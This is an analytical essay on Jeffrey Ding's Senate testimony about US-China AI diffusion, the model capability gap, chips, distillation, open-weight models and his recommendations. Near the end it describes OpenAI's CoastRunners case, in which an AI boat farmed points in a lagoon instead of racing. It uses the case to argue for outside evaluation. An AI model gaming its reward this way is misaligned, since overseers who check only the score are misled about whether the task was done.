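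The best evidence on small firms comes from *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, a November 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Barwick, Fang and colleagues. They studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers already used. From April 2024 the system could write and edit product titles, images and videos. From July it could also compare a shop with its competitors, suggest products and suppliers, and help with customer service. Each seller got a free month and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

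Barwick and colleagues had records of every firm's AI requests, operations and sales from October 2023 to July 2025. They concentrated on firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, about $700,000. They matched firms that adopted the system with similar firms that had not, then compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, mostly because the number of orders rose by 47 percent. For a shop selling 10,000 yuan of goods a month, that would mean about 5,160 yuan in extra sales (not profit) for a fee of 99 yuan.

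The smallest firms had the largest proportional gains. Adopters changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. They also gave buyers more information, which helped most in markets where demand was hard to predict. New firms and products entered categories where buyers and sellers had lacked information. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI enlarged the market as well as moving customers between shops.

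Ambitious shopkeepers may be more likely both to adopt AI and to grow, so AI may not have caused the growth. Matching similar firms reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Barwick and colleagues therefore also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on an outside influence that should affect sales only through adoption. This analysis confirmed their results.

The study seriously challenges Ding's account of why small businesses struggle. These sellers did not need to hire an AI engineer or connect a model to their own data, because the platform had done that work for all of them. If other industries can get AI this way, a shortage of ordinary engineers will matter less than Ding's theory predicts. It may still matter in factories, where machines and processes differ between sites. Online retail is also close to the consumer services where Ding already thought China did well,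 and the study does not compare Chinese sellers with American ones.

Wong (2026), in *Small firms in mainland China adopting AI more readily than large ones*, reports that technology leaders described a similar pattern at a forum in Bali in July. This is the opposite of what Ding's implementation gap would suggest, but a remark at a business forum is much weaker evidence than the platform's records.

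### Does China now spread AI well?

Some analysts think China has already turned its weakness into a strength. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may be years ahead in deploying AI at scale, with systems at work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Luong says this advantage could grow because cheap open-weight models let factories adopt AI, and the factories then produce data not found on any website, which developers use to improve the next models. Chan adds that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

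Part of this case relies on the spread of Chinese AI abroad, which is different from the spread of AI within China. Chan and Luong both point to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models among developers abroad, and Chan notes that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service. Airbnb is an American firm, so under Ding's definition its use of a foreign invention counts towards American diffusion capacity. Chan also told the House committee that American start-ups and established firms were driving adoption across the US economy.

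Others doubt that China's economy can make good use of AI. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, blame a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. A factory that cannot sell what it already makes has little reason to pay for a system that would help it make more. China also lacks workers with the right skills, as Ding predicted. Gong said at Davos that the country was short of 5 million workers able to use AI.

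On balance, the older digital gap Ding described has narrowed, and cost is a much smaller barrier for small firms than it was. It is much less clear whether Chinese firms now use AI as intensively as American ones. The evidence for China's strength consists largely of plans, robots and individual successes, and the surveys that compare the two countries directly are too crude to answer the question.

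Ding had still not updated the 83rd-place ranking or the count of 29 universities when the Foreign Policy Research Institute published his *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* in September 2024. He again concluded that China had a deficit, and suggested that Washington should worry less about China overtaking the United States and more about the risks of a "peaking power" facing a long slowdown.

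By March 2025, interviewers were asking whether that conclusion still held. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, host Kaiser Kuo asked Ding whether China's technology companies and its new enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. They also discussed how Ding might revise the China chapter in a second edition of his book.

Ding has since put more emphasis on what the United States could lose. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* sets out his case for treating AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. In a January 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding welcomed the Trump administration's recognition that slow adoption was holding AI back. But he said its policies overall had done much more to hurt than help America's ability to spread AI over the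 coming decades. If he is right, the American advantage he described to the Senate could shrink even if China doesn't get better at spreading technology.

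## Chinese language models and Ding's advice to Congress

In his written statement to the Senate, Ding said China was "years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models. By late 2026, most estimates put the gap at four to nine months. The smaller gap matters for his advice to Congress because he had used China's long lag to argue that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind.

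### The case for a gap of years

The phrase comes from *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), an article that Ding published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 with Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist at Columbia University. The three based their estimate on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who thought their country's models were at least two or three years behind. The three also gave examples of disappointing Chinese systems, including Ernie Bot, the search company Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, which was shown only in prerecorded demonstrations at its launch.

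Their figures on chips came from an earlier study, Ding and Xiao's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), which examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Developers had trained 17 of them on chips from the American company Nvidia and three on Chinese chips; the chips used for the other six were unknown. Nearly all these models came out before the export controls of October 2022, while Chinese laboratories could still buy Nvidia's best chips. The count therefore shows which chips developers preferred, but it is weaker evidence of what they could have done without Nvidia's.

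One of the three exceptions was PanGu-α, which Huawei trained in 2021 on 2,048 of its own processors. It was larger than GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, but Huawei stopped training it early, after using a little over a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3. A large model with so little training is unlikely to perform as well as it could.

Ding's most striking evidence was ChatGPT's lead on prompts in Chinese, but he didn't name the leaderboards he had in mind.

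He gave four causes for the lag.

- Chinese laboratories depended on Western ones to open up new lines of research. Toner and her co-authors compared them to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream.
- Censorship forced developers to block many subjects, and the available methods were so crude that blocking a subject could make a model less useful in general. One Chinese chief executive joked that the models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.
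- High-quality text in Chinese was scarce. Ding added this cause in his written statement.
- China could not make the most advanced chips.

The claim that Chinese models were years behind is hard to reconcile with Ding's earlier work. In April 2023 Ding and Xiao had written that the best Chinese models were "not far behind the state of the art". They relied partly on each model's parameter count, a measure that the June article called misleading. Their sample also ended in November 2022, so it missed GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March. That may explain the change of view, but Ding did not mention the earlier judgement to the committee.

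### The argument that a follower can still win

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang noticed the discrepancy. They had managed the CIA's collection of Chinese scientific publications and, like Toner, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their comments for a Senate forum that December, *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (Hannas and Chang, 2023), quoted Ding and Xiao's April finding to show that it conflicted with the June article. Hannas and Chang called it reasonable to argue that America's lead left time to slow down for safety, but said nobody knew how long the lead would last.

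They objected mainly that China "doesn't need to be at the cutting edge to win". Following the investor Kai-Fu Lee, they argued that useful applications mattered more than the best algorithms, and that China excelled at applications. Lee had just launched a model, Yi, that used the architecture of Meta's Llama. They added that China was good at acquiring foreign technology, legally or otherwise, and that it was funding other routes to human-level AI in case language models did not lead there.

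The argument about applications is close to Ding's own theory, except that Hannas and Chang thought China was good at putting technology to use. Under either view, a large gap between the best models is weak evidence of who would win, so Ding had to rely mainly on his evidence about adoption.

### The gap in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap in hacking skills, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). On the institute's 70 narrow tests, the leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Zhipu), did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.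 The gap was somewhat longer on extended hacking tasks than on narrow ones.

On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. The ranking came from Arena, where people compare the output of different models and vote. But Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that a joint American and British assessment had put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. That figure is uncertain because CAISI based its preliminary estimate on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

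Some estimates are much lower. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) put the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October. Such percentages are hard to interpret because scores bunch together when several models approach the top of a test. By contrast, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

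These estimates mostly compare models that the public can use. Froman pointed out that leading American companies were holding back their most advanced systems, so the gap between the best models on each side may be larger. AI also improves faster than it did in 2023, so an eight-month lag now could represent as much progress as a much longer lag did then. Ding was right that the American lead would endure, but anyone who took "years, not months" as a guide to the next few years would have badly underestimated Chinese laboratories.

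### Which of Ding's causes still matter

Chinese laboratories still depend on American ones, though more directly than Ding described. American companies and the White House accuse them of large-scale distillation, in which a developer sends hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire said this reproduces a significant part of an expensive training process at almost no cost. As evidence, he noted that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The slipstream comparison fits this quite well, but a cyclist in a slipstream can also stay close to the leader for a long time, so dependence may help explain both why the gap has shrunk and why it has not closed.

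Chips matter too. Colin Kahl later wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. According to McGuire, the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, the best Chinese model of the summer still needed American hardware. The Asia Society report argues that denying China chips cannot preserve the American lead, because the lead shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. But it might have shrunk even more without them. Toner told Fortune in 2025 that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China.

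Censorship has proved less of a handicap than Ding expected. CAISI listed it among the problems with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but a model that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square can still write excellent code. Beijing had also softened one of the rules that worried Toner and her co-authors. A draft from April 2023 would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, but the final version, which took effect a month before the hearing, required only measures to improve its accuracy. The shortage of Chinese text probably matters least of the four causes, since developers can train on English, computer code and text generated by other models.

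### What became of the three recommendations

Ding's first recommendation was to keep calm and avoid overhyping China's abilities. He rejected the claim that regulating AI in the United States would let China race ahead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned the Senate of this danger in May 2023. Toner and her co-authors replied that China was far behind and that its developers faced much stricter rules. They recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist.

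Washington has not kept calm. In July 2026 McGuire said it would be extremely hard politically, and perhaps unwise, to adopt rules that let China materially narrow the gap. He also called urgently for regulation, but he wanted to widen the lead first by cutting China off from American computing power. His argument seriously challenges Ding's advice, because a country that leads by six months has less room for delay than one that leads by three years. But it does not show that every safety rule would make the United States lose its lead. Testing a model before release might take weeks, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would have to wait for those models too.

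Ding's second recommendation was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. He hoped it would produce more balanced comparisons of China and the United States. Congress does not appear to have revived it. Hannas and Chang wanted a similar body, a national centre to follow Chinese science through published sources. They estimated that fewer than 100 people in the United States had the language skills and technical knowledge for this work, while China had about 100,000 people tracking foreign science.

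CAISI now does part of the job by running the same tests on Chinese and American models, but it is part of the Commerce Department and does not work for Congress. Its comparisons concentrate on what the best models can do, which is the emphasis on innovation that Ding wanted to correct. An office built around his theory would also measure how many hospitals and machine shops in each country use AI, and what they use it for.

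Ding's third recommendation was to fund AI adoption. He wanted community colleges to train more AI workers, and applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses. A field service might send an engineer to a small factory to see whether AI could spot faulty parts. When Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked about threats to American diffusion capacity, Ding also suggested vouchers that small firms could spend on AI. He said the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had taken some steps towards a broader workforce, but that American policy still focused too heavily on research spending.

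The federal government has accepted Ding's view that slow adoption is a problem more readily than his recommendations for fixing it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named slow adoption as a bottleneck and proposed centres where firms could try out AI tools. But the administration's 2026 budget request would have ended federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network that helps small manufacturers adopt new technology. The network is about the closest thing the United States has to the field services Ding recommended.

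### Do open models help China?

Warner raised open models with LeCun first, saying that talk of "democratizing access" reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later. LeCun repeated his case for a common platform and added that models became useful only when somebody adapted them to a particular job. He then turned to Ding's argument, saying that open platforms favour the United States because new ideas spread very quickly through American industry, an effect that more isolated countries do not get.

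Warner then asked Ding whether open models would still help China's military and intelligence services, even if the rest of the country adopted them slowly. Ding called this a tough debate, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript. He agreed that openness helps spread fundamental architecture, such as the protocols that run the internet, but he was less convinced that it suited specific, powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, in which outside developers send requests to a model on the company's computers without receiving a copy. This lets the company set rules and refuse customers, and it did not serve developers in China.

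Warner's worry was well founded. LeCun confirmed later in the hearing that Alibaba was offering Llama 2 on its cloud service outside China, and Lee's Yi followed within two months. But controlled access has also proved leaky, because distillation works through the same kind of service that Ding recommended. A company can block users in China, but it struggles to recognise a laboratory that hides behind thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

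LeCun had assumed that the common platform would be American. By April 2026, according to the Asia Society report, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. This has changed the debate in Washington. McGuire said nobody there was pushing to ban open-weight models in general, but the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. He supported that ban, partly because Chinese models might put security flaws into the code they write for American firms. He also warned that users can easily strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, which supports Ding's distinction between basic architecture and powerful systems. LeCun's side can cite The Decoder's report that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off a cyberattack.

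### "Fortress America" or "run faster"

James Lankford of Oklahoma asked how far American companies should go in research partnerships with China. Ding contrasted a "Fortress America" approach, which tries to stop any technological secret from leaking, with a "run faster" approach, which accepts some leaks because open exchange helps American companies even more. He chose the second, saying that openness would always favour the United States in the long run.

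Lankford asked Ding what he based this on, and Ding cited satellites. The United States had once strictly controlled exports of satellite technology, he said, but relaxed the rules after Chinese companies bought parts from Europe and elsewhere instead. Lankford replied that satellites were already a developed technology. He said that AI was still taking shape, and that a partner involved in the work could send each discovery home almost as soon as anyone made it. The United States worked with Russia on the Space Station, he added, but it would not have worked with the Soviet Union in the earliest days of the space programme.

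Michael Bennet of Colorado sided with Lankford. He blamed a "complete lack of export controls" and poor protection of intellectual property for letting China become a near-equal in space without paying the full cost of development.

Neither account of space is quite right. The United States did have controls. Congress put commercial satellites under the strict rules for weapons exports in 1999, and in 2011 it barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China. Ding was right that European firms had begun selling satellites without American parts, but when Congress relaxed the satellite rules in 2013, it kept the ban on exports to China. China's progress under these restrictions suggests that controls may slow a determined rival without stopping it.

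Ding and Xiao's own study contains some evidence for Lankford's concern about AI. Its list of developers includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which built a leading image and video model with Peking University in 2021. The study also lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University as developers of the first GLM model, from the same year. Five years later, GLM-5.2 was among the best open-weight models in the world. The early collaboration may have contributed little to GLM-5.2, and American researchers learned from it too.

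However, the leaks that most worry Washington in 2026 did not come through research partnerships. Moonshot did not need a joint laboratory to query an American model or use chips in Thailand, so closing such partnerships would have done little to prevent either. McGuire's plan to restrict computing power is narrower than the approach Ding rejected, and Ding's satellite example is a weaker argument against it because China cannot yet buy equally good chips in large numbers from anyone else.

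### Investment, regulation and the racing boat

John Cornyn of Texas said American investors had supplied about $40 billion, or 37 percent, of the capital that Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2021. The figure, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the total value of deals that included American investors, so it also counts money from their co-investors. Cornyn asked how well export controls and investment rules were slowing China down. Ding addressed only investment. He supported Cornyn's proposal to make such investments more transparent, but noted that some of the profits return to the United States and may raise productivity there. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 go further than transparency and ban some investments in Chinese AI, and Congress wrote limits on outbound investment into law that December.

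Ding told Cornyn that rules for particular sectors were a good starting point, with stricter ones for dangerous uses such as running a nuclear power plant. Language models were harder to assign to a sector because they have so many uses. He told Ossoff that sensible rules can help adoption in the long run, which is plausible, but he gave no example of a technology that had spread further because of regulation.

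Ding gave an example of how AI can go wrong without anyone intending harm. An AI system was learning to steer a boat around a course, he said, and it learned that crashing immediately was the quickest way to score because its programmers had specified its reward badly. Warner retold this as a story about a boat that was supposed to destroy enemies but rammed them instead, and his staff then reminded him that it was a race.

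Ding's version was also slightly inaccurate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment with the video game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing into other boats and catching fire, but the crashes earned no points. It never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

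The correct version supports Ding's point better than his own, because the boat looked successful to anyone who checked only the score, while a boat that crashes immediately has obviously failed. Ding concluded that companies should not be the only judges of whether their systems are safe. He suggested that laboratories let outside researchers study a model at several stages of training to see how its behaviour was changing before its release.
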